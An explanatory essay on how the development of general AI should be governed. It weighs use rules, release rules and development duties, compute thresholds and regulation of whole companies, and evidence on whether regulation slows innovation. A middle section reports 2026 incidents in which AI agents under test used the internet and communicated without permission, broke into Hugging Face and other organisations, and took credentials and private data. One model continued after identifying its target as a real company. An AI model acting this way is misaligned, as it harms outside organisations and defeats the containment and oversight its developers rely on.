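# Regulation or risk assessment: how the development of general AI should be governed

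## What the choice is, and the terms it turns on

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, aim to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Here, "general AI" means both AGI and the general-purpose models leading towards it.

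Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to govern the development of general AI. One approach is for governments to write rules on how companies release AI and how people use it. Another is for developers to analyse the risks while they are building a system, and change the design where necessary. People often present these approaches, labelled "regulation" and "risk assessment", as rivals. The nature of the choice depends on how a model is made and who can intervene during the process.

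### The life of a general-purpose model

Development starts with planning, when the developer decides how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and how much computing power to buy. Staff and contractors then collect and clean the data. Even at this early stage, developers can reduce some dangers, for instance by removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. Few people outside the company need to know that the project exists, although suppliers of chips or data centres may guess.

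Training comes next and has two parts. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Government policies on access to computing power or data strongly affect pre-training because it needs so much of both. In post-training, the developer refines the resulting "base model", for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

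Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, so a bad result can still change how they build it. Outside evaluators and governments can take part if the developer lets them. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Developers would give the government access to a new model for up to thirty days. Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Fortune, 2026, *Baffling*).

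A company may then use a model internally before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Engineers might use the new model to write software or to help build its successor. Outsiders know especially little about this stage, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes it as a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals. The company's managers and board can act at this stage, but a government can act only if a law or an agreement gives it a way to find out what is happening. The American testing framework, which the government has not published, would reportedly limit access to a model by the company's own employees during the review.

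Release means making the model available to others. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, and users can more easily remove its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower risk without taking away the underlying ability, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Governments can intervene at release or afterwards. According to the Center for American Progress, in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to the frontier developer Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced their removal from public access.

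Most people use AI models through products made by someone other than the model's developer. Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a developer's model, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to sort job applications. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the software firm is a "downstream provider" and the supermarket a "deployer". The firm decides what the tool looks for, and the supermarket decides whether a person reads the applications it rejects. The developer controls neither decision. Regulators who already oversee employment, banking or medicine can often act at this stage under laws that don't mention AI. But the developer keeps updating the model, so a product can change after everyone has approved it.

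### Regulation, risk assessment and risk management

Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, uses "regulation" to mean all binding legal rules that aim to influence behaviour in the public interest. The definition covers statutes and the rules agencies write under them. It excludes voluntary commitments by companies, such as those made at the White House.

In the AI Act and most safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how severe it is, and comparing the result with a limit. Risk management is the assessment plus the decisions and changes that follow from it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a sequence common to many industries, from planning to mitigation, meant to eliminate a risk or reduce it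 to an acceptable level.

People often use "risk assessment" and "risk management" interchangeably, but a developer can assess a risk carefully and then ignore the result. In 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. That testing was risk assessment. The developers then added safeguards before releasing the models, which was risk management. Anyone who proposes "risk assessment" as the way to govern general AI presumably wants both, but a law or pledge that mentions only assessment may not get developers to act on what they find.

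Lawyers also distinguish rules that apply before harm, which they call *ex ante*, from liability after it. *Ex ante* rules set out in advance what a company must do, and a regulator can penalise a breach even if nobody has been hurt. The AI Act works this way. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes its four tiers of AI use: prohibited uses, tightly regulated "high-risk" uses, uses that carry only transparency duties, and uses that the law leaves largely alone. Under liability, someone who has been harmed goes to court and must show that the company caused the harm and, in many cases, that it was careless. If they succeed, the court awards compensation. The prospect of paying may make companies careful beforehand, but the law does not specify what care requires. The two approaches can also work together, since a claimant can point to a rule that the company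 broke, or to a risk analysis that its managers read and set aside.

### Stage and legal force

"Regulation or risk assessment" conflates two separate questions. The first is at which stage of a model's life somebody should have to act. A duty can apply to a particular application of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis (a use rule), to making a model available to others (a release rule), or to planning, training, testing and internal deployment (a development duty). The second question is whether the duty is legally binding. The answer to one does not settle the other, since duties on use and duties on development both exist in binding and voluntary forms.

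| | Attaches to a use | Attaches to development |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as analysing CVs | The EU AI Act's duty on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| **Voluntary** | Sector profiles under the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

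Binding rules on how AI is used are the most familiar kind. Euronews (2025) lists evaluating school exams, loan applications and CVs as examples of high-risk uses. Companies do not have to meet the requirements for uses like these until December 2027, because an amending regulation extended the deadlines. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the European Commission's timeline (2025).

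Those duties on general-purpose models are an example of what the slogan leaves out, a law that itself requires risk assessment. Providers of the most advanced models must assess "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, arising from what these models can do. One way to meet this obligation is to follow a Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the Code's safety chapter undertake to identify systemic risks, analyse each one, and set criteria in advance for what is acceptable. They then decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, but a company that declines to sign must still comply with the Act by some other route. It is less clear how far back into development the obligation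 reaches, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

In the voluntary row, NIST's framework calls for organisations to state why they are developing a system and in what setting it will operate, and Ziosi and colleagues note that its "use-case profiles" adapt the advice to sectors such as finance and healthcare. The Accord covers developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for four layers of checks, including external evaluators and independent oversight at board level. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it.

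Release rules would need a third column, and the American scheme for testing models before release would go in its voluntary row. The columns also overlap. The AI Act's ban on certain forms of harmful manipulation appears to regulate only use, but the European Commission advises that complying with it may require safeguards in the design and development of AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. The rows overlap too. Most AI risk management was still voluntary when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it legally required, and the Accord itself refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

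Someone who prefers risk assessment still has to decide whether the law should require developers to do it, and someone who prefers regulation still has to decide which stage it should apply to.

### Why generality makes the choice harder

For most products the question of stage hardly arises, because the maker knows what the product is for. The AI Act relies on this knowledge when it refers to a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider has specified, and to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", what people can be expected to do with it instead. A self-driving car fits this scheme well enough, and the people with a stake in it, though many, can be listed. IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard from an engineers' association, uses such cars as an example and lists drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others.

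The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do the same. Customers find uses that nobody at the company had thought of, and an ability that is valuable in one setting can be dangerous in another. A model that writes working software, for example, can also help write malicious code. What a model can do depends partly on how users phrase their requests and on the tools and other software they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature for this reason. They add that the division of roles is also breaking down. Some companies both build models and sell products based on them, and customers who further train other companies' models become developers of a kind.

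This is a problem for both approaches. A legislature that regulates by use can only plan for the uses it knows about, and a new use may fit no category or fall into one meant for less harmful uses. A developer that assesses risk during training has to estimate harm from products that do not exist yet. Its tests are of limited help because new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and test performance does not reliably predict real-world risk. One response is to act earlier, on the model itself, since all the uses depend on it. Another is to act later, when there is a specific product to examine.

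### The main camps

Advocates of use rules alone want the law to regulate applications such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, and to leave the building of models to developers. Supporters of development duties want binding obligations on companies while they plan, train and test models. Some developers have asked for such obligations. According to the summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework with requirements including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits.

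Supporters of voluntary commitments want companies to police themselves, with government as a partner. They include the Trump administration, whose vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing of the Accord, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Signing did not commit a company to this view permanently, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the pact was only "a start". Those who want a ban think nobody should build the most powerful systems at all, or not until their safety is much better understood. In 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter urging a moratorium on training more powerful models, an early and temporary version of this demand.

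## Deciding what to govern: the use, the release or the development of a model

### The case for regulating uses

People who want the law to cover only applications of AI usually argue first that a model's risks depend on how it is used. A model that summarises newspaper articles for a student might, in a hospital, summarise a patient's notes and leave out an allergy. An inspector who examined the model before release could not have known how it would be used, but the hospital does and can have a nurse check the summaries.

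Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, wanted lawmakers to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. In his newsletter *The Batch* in June 2024, he used the analogy of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wrote that it would make no sense to hold the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb.

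Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He compared rules for the leading models to rules for jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented one. The comparison works only while dangerous AI does not exist. His concern for research is harder to dismiss, since a developer who needs permission to experiment will probably experiment less.

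Rules on use are also easier to write. Schuett compares three ways to define which AI systems a law covers: by how developers built them, what people use them for, or what they can do. Only definitions based on use avoid covering many systems that need no regulation. For example, lawmakers can define exactly what a law on facial recognition by the police covers. But two systems with the same use may carry different risks, and new uses will keep appearing, so Schuett recommends combining all three approaches.

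These arguments nearly decided the shape of the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. They wrote that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Under their proposal, developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", although they proposed no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a start-up that stood to gain, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The proposal failed, and in December 2023 negotiators agreed on legal duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most capable.

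A year later, California made the opposite choice on a bill that mostly regulated development. Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and, after an amendment, at least $100 million worth of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe its two main parts in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. First, developers would have had to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Second, they would have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if they failed and a critical harm followed. Before training a covered model, a developer would also have needed a written safety protocol, protection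 against theft and a way to shut the model down completely.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", took critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. This is the argument for regulating how models are used. Newsom also warned of a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A legislature could answer that second objection by putting duties on more developers. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

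Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the view, which supporters of use rules tend to hold, that such rules are the lighter option. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or healthcare. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Better drafting could remove that absurdity, but a law on uses would still apply to every business that uses AI, while only five to ten American firms build frontier models.

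### Where use rules run out

A rule that governs use has to specify which uses it covers. For AGI, Schuett thinks that defining applications is "less fruitful", because generality is what makes a system AGI. Generality is too vague to serve as a legal test, so the law might instead apply to systems with some narrower ability that could lead to AGI, such as repeatedly improving their own performance. Schuett does not argue for duties during development, but if a law depends on what a model can do, someone has to find that out, and the developer is in the best position to do so while building the model.

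Some dangers also arise before a model has any users. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. A duty placed on a firm that buys access to the model would fall on the wrong party, because the firm will generally be unable to detect the tendency or do much about it, and may itself be deceived.

Someone who steals a model's weights will not follow rules on its use, and can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that no AI company had then reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but keeping out the most capable states would take the fifth. A release rule does not help if the model is stolen before release. It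 can help with open-weight models, but only if they are checked before the weights are published.

In 2023 and 2024, the claim that a model could harm outsiders before its release was still largely theoretical, so opponents of imposing duties during development could reasonably ask for an example.

### The test-environment incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events began in May, when the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In many of these runs the agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other, but they found ways to do both.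 An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the problem did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, and testing resumed.

The tests measured how well the models could exploit weaknesses in software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on those tasks began to share discoveries and look for answers outside OpenAI. From 10 July they gained access to Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials to the company's messaging platform. Agents also copied some private test data stored on Hugging Face into a public dataset. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own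 network. OpenAI's security monitoring issued an alert on 19 July.

Hugging Face, the victim, had already disclosed the intrusion by then. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. In updates, OpenAI added that the agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services, and that the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

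A release rule would never have applied to that prototype, and use rules would have applied only if the law counted testing a model as a use. OpenAI had strong safeguards for its products but had not extended them to these tests. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

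The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open.

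In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. It continued after identifying the company as real. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and used what it collected to get into a security company's infrastructure. The third model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was unrelated to the exercise, and stopped. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

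Public bodies had similar experiences. In September the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on its Medicare statistics portal, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that collates press reports, dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August and notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The delay angered ministers as much as the intrusion did, and OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The incident led the prime minister's department (PM&C) to produce its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which considered reporting obligations, criminal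 offences and the government's own defences.

The American cases were milder. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported that agents had read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission sites and accessed Census Bureau data. The research lab Transluce found a failed attempt, apparently by OpenAI agents, to hack an Education Department website. The department found no sign of any effect.

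*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027, although the AI Act's exemption for research may hinder them.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies, though the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. The reported damage was tiny compared with the mass casualties that SB 1047's sponsors had in mind. Opponents of development duties can also point out that breaking into computers is already a crime, but computer-crime laws usually depend on a person's intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

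The break-ins at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three victims are more awkward for supporters of development duties, because they happened during safety tests, which such duties would presumably make more common. A law that required developers to test for dangerous abilities but ignored how they contained the tests could make such break-ins more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their controls without waiting for a law. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. Still, these measures came after the harm, and the outsiders affected had no say in the precautions that might have prevented it.

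### Approving a training run in stages

If harm can begin during training, a regulator might want to know about a training run before it starts. Belfield describes how a government could start by requiring notification and gradually move to requiring approval. Companies would first have to tell the government about any planned frontier training run, meaning one that is larger than any so far and might threaten national security.

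As models became more capable, the regulator could also demand a risk assessment before a training run. The company might submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power stations already need one. For a training run, it would cover the model's expected abilities, the risks, the security arrangements and the testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on the safety case or carry out the risk assessment themselves.

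Eventually the company might need permission for a training run. Regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in advance, and Belfield proposes that a training run should not go ahead unless they are satisfied that its risks are low enough.

Rules on protecting model weights would also become stricter, perhaps with help from intelligence agencies. To catch secret training runs, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. In one version, the auditor's system sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Before release, independent bodies would test the finished model, and the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. A government could enforce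 these requirements by stopping companies that refused oversight from accumulating enough advanced chips.

Belfield expects the extra burden to be small, because companies already plan such expensive projects carefully and would mostly be sharing work they do anyway. That may be true of the paperwork, but it is less clear that delays would be small if a regulator with few experts had to approve each training run.

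Regulators would also have to base approval largely on predictions, because, as Belfield concedes, developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. If an official had reviewed OpenAI's plans in spring 2026, they would have been very unlikely to predict that agents would organise themselves and break into another company. But the official could have asked what the agents would be able to connect to, whether anyone would be monitoring them, and who had the authority to stop the run. A company can answer those questions before training starts, and at OpenAI the answers would have mattered. Approval alone would still not have been enough, because the first warning signs appeared after training had begun.

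### Who is covered: the compute threshold

Any such scheme needs a way to determine which developers it covers. Governments have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A company can estimate this number before training begins, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the potential for systemic risk. SB 1047 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

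A common approximation is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. (Some models use only part of themselves for each token, in which case only the active parameters count.)

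As an illustration, take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

**6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The model's training compute would be above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. Reaching the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with the same number of parameters would take about 83 trillion tokens. Training on 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but it wouldn't make the model noticeably safer.

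Supporters of compute thresholds accept that the line is rough, but they like that it affects very few developers. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ could be possible by 2030. That run would need about as much power as a city of a million people and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, so few companies could attempt it, and they would find it hard to hide.

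All this assumes that developers will keep improving their models mainly by using more training compute, and Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would make much less sense otherwise. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the assumption was already in doubt by September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, when OpenAI released o1. This model works through a problem at length before answering, and does better on many tasks with more time. The computing power it uses to answer, called inference compute, does not count towards a training threshold. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

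A threshold for individual models also does not account for what several can do together. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether hundreds of small models working in parallel were really less dangerous than one large one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were not small, but OpenAI thinks they achieved far more by pooling their discoveries than any of them might have alone.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total compute in 2025, and expected its share to rise. Suppose pre-training takes 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If post-training makes up 10 per cent of the total, the model ends at about 9.4 × 10²⁴, under the European threshold, but at 20 per cent it ends at about 1.06 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. Legislators must also decide whether to count failed experiments, or the compute that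 another model used to generate training data. Companies near the threshold will favour whichever answer keeps them under it. Computing also gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms.

A legislature could avoid the arithmetic by regulating any model with a specified dangerous ability, which is close to what Schuett suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer who discovered the ability would bring itself under the law, and so would have a reason not to look for it. This matters because the public currently depends on developers to look for such abilities.

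### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. They give the example of a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties relating to its activities as a whole. They take no position on how strict those duties should be. They would keep rules on models and uses but rely on them less. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

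Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. This is one reason why American law regulates many financial firms as firms. They think a frontier developer is more like a bank. Its models change constantly, and some of its risks have little to do with any particular model. For instance, a rival state might steal a valuable research method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Two models might also be dangerous in combination, if one is a skilled agent and the other knows about biological weapons.

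The 2026 incidents support this view. At Anthropic, the immediate problems were a misunderstanding with a contractor and a lack of live monitoring. At OpenAI, the models' behaviour was a large part of the problem, but so was the fact that early warnings did not reach the people who could have acted on them. Measuring training compute would not have revealed these organisational weaknesses, but examining how each company ran its tests might have.

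Spending is also easier for a legislator to understand than FLOP, and the list of the biggest spenders changes more slowly than the list of the best models. But spending is also only a proxy, so a developer that found a cheap way to build a powerful model would escape regulation, as would someone who downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards. Companies would argue about which projects count as advanced AI research, particularly near the $1 billion threshold, and might split the work among subsidiaries unless the law treated related firms as one. A legislature could combine the two approaches by using a compute threshold to decide which companies are covered and then regulating all their risky activities.

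Whichever test it uses, a legislature still has to decide when the duties apply, because each point of control misses some kinds of harm.

| Harm | Use rules | Release rules | Development duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions in hiring or lending | Can reach: the employer or lender can check decisions | Mostly cannot: the developer may not know the use | Partly: the developer can test for general bias |
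| Misuse of a model on the developer's servers | Partly: mainly by punishing users afterwards | Can reach: the law can require safeguards before access | Can reach: the developer can limit dangerous abilities in training |
| Misuse of published weights | Only where authorities can find the user | Only before publication | Only before publication |
| Theft of weights or research secrets | Cannot | Cannot, if the theft comes before release | Can reach through security rules, though secrets need duties on the company as well as the model |
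| A tendency to deceive, learned in training | Mostly cannot: users can rarely detect it | Partly: only if tests reveal it | Partly: the developer can look for it and retrain |
| Agents attacking outsiders during training or tests | Cannot, unless the law treats testing as a use | Cannot | Can reach through containment, monitoring and power to stop a run |
| Harm from a company's own use of an unreleased model | Can reach if the law covers that use, such as financial trading | Cannot | Can reach if the duties cover internal deployment |

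## The objection that regulation slows innovation, burdens small firms and helps China

Duties on AI development can cover harms that other rules miss, but complying with them takes time and money. David Sacks, who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI until he moved to the president's science council in 2026, objects that such duties would slow innovation, burden small firms and help China. These objections depend on different facts, so one may apply to a particular rule even if the others do not.

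### Innovation and the cost of delay

In August 2026 Sacks attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting the government to check frontier models. Such a system would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", Sacks wrote, in words that appear in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). (A DMV is an American driving-licence office, proverbially slow.)

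He means the benefits that people forgo while a product waits for approval. If a new model would help doctors find a treatment sooner, some patients may die during the wait. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because one who approves a dangerous model will face an inquiry, but nobody can identify the patients whom a delay harmed.

In its simplest form, a review is worth the delay if

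**p × r × H > b × d**

Here p is the probability that the model would cause a disaster without the review, r is the share of that risk the review removes, H is the cost of the disaster, b is the model's monthly benefit and d is the delay in months. To use invented numbers, suppose the model brings benefits of $3 billion a month and the review takes two months, so the delay costs $6 billion. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion and the review removes half the risk, the review is worthwhile when p is above 1.2 per cent.

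Sacks is right that the calculation should include the delay. But b includes only the benefit the new model adds to those people can already use, and a deadline can limit d. The American testing scheme, for example, gives the government at most thirty days. The main difficulty is estimating p, because informed people disagree enormously about it and can't use the inequality to settle their disagreement.

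Fortune's columnist replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a fair point about regulation in general, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint about queues, because the city inspects kitchens and does not approve each new dish. The example supports regulating AI companies more than it supports approving every model.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Liability doesn't make companies wait for approval, but it works less well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. The EU will have both regulation and liability from 9 December 2026, when strict product-liability rules, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, start to apply alongside the AI Act.

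A stronger version of the objection is that rules discourage investment altogether. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Economists have tested similar claims about older laws.

#### Privacy law and venture capital

The EU began to enforce its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. If the two markets would otherwise have moved together, any gap that opened afterwards is the effect of the law.

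MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports that the economists found 17.6 per cent fewer deals in the EU and 39.6 per cent less money per deal, relative to the United States. Companies up to three years old had 19 per cent fewer deals. Another analysis by Wagman and Jia, announced in PR Newswire's *Analysis GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, found that monthly deals fell by 26.1 per cent and the average amount by 33.8 per cent. Both analyses found declines, but the size evidently depends on the method and the period.

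The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, adds a comparison with the rest of the world. Investment fell much less in the two years between the law's adoption and its enforcement than afterwards, and the drop was largest for newer companies, those that rely on data and those that sell to consumers. A follow-up covering 2014 to 2019, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors in particular made fewer deals in the EU and invested less money there.

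This is good evidence that a broad law can deter investors in the short run, but weaker evidence that it reduces innovation. When an investor moves money from Berlin to Boston, the European figure falls and the American one rises, so the gap between them overstates the total loss. Venture deals are also not a direct measure of invention, and the data end in 2019.

The result also does not carry over easily to frontier AI. The GDPR applies to almost any business that keeps data on customers in Europe, while most proposals for development duties apply to a handful of companies, which raise money around the world. A frontier developer would also gain little by relocating if the duties apply to any company that sells in a large market. The finding about young companies is more relevant, and is a reason to be careful in setting the threshold above which an AI law applies.

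#### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used administrative records and patents to study firms near that threshold. They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below it. These firms also responded less when demand for their products rose, presumably because growth would bring them under the rules.

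The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to the data and estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by 5 to 6 per cent. The rules reduced incremental inventions but did not seem to reduce radical ones.

Companies near any threshold have the same reason to stay under it as French firms with just under fifty employees. An AI developer, for example, could trim a training run to just below 10²⁵ FLOP. But the French percentage should not be applied to frontier AI, because the French rules concern employment and their fifty-person threshold is not relevant to frontier developers.

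#### The price of the AI Act

In a 2021 study for the European Commission, researchers led by the think tank CEPS estimated the costs of complying with the AI Act. They estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the draft law, used the CEPS study in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to predict that the law would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. The CEPS researchers replied that he had ignored their main qualifications. Their highest figures applied only to high-risk systems at companies that had no suitable procedures already. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems to be high-risk.

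Both sides estimated the cost of the 2021 draft, which regulated uses and set no duties for general-purpose models. Their figures may be useful to a firm that sells recruitment software, but they are almost no use for estimating what a frontier developer would pay to comply.

#### Redirecting innovation

The arguments so far consider only whether rules reduce innovation. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should care about the direction of innovation. He wants them to prevent companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Companies would instead work on "Tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks that combination and stays under human control.

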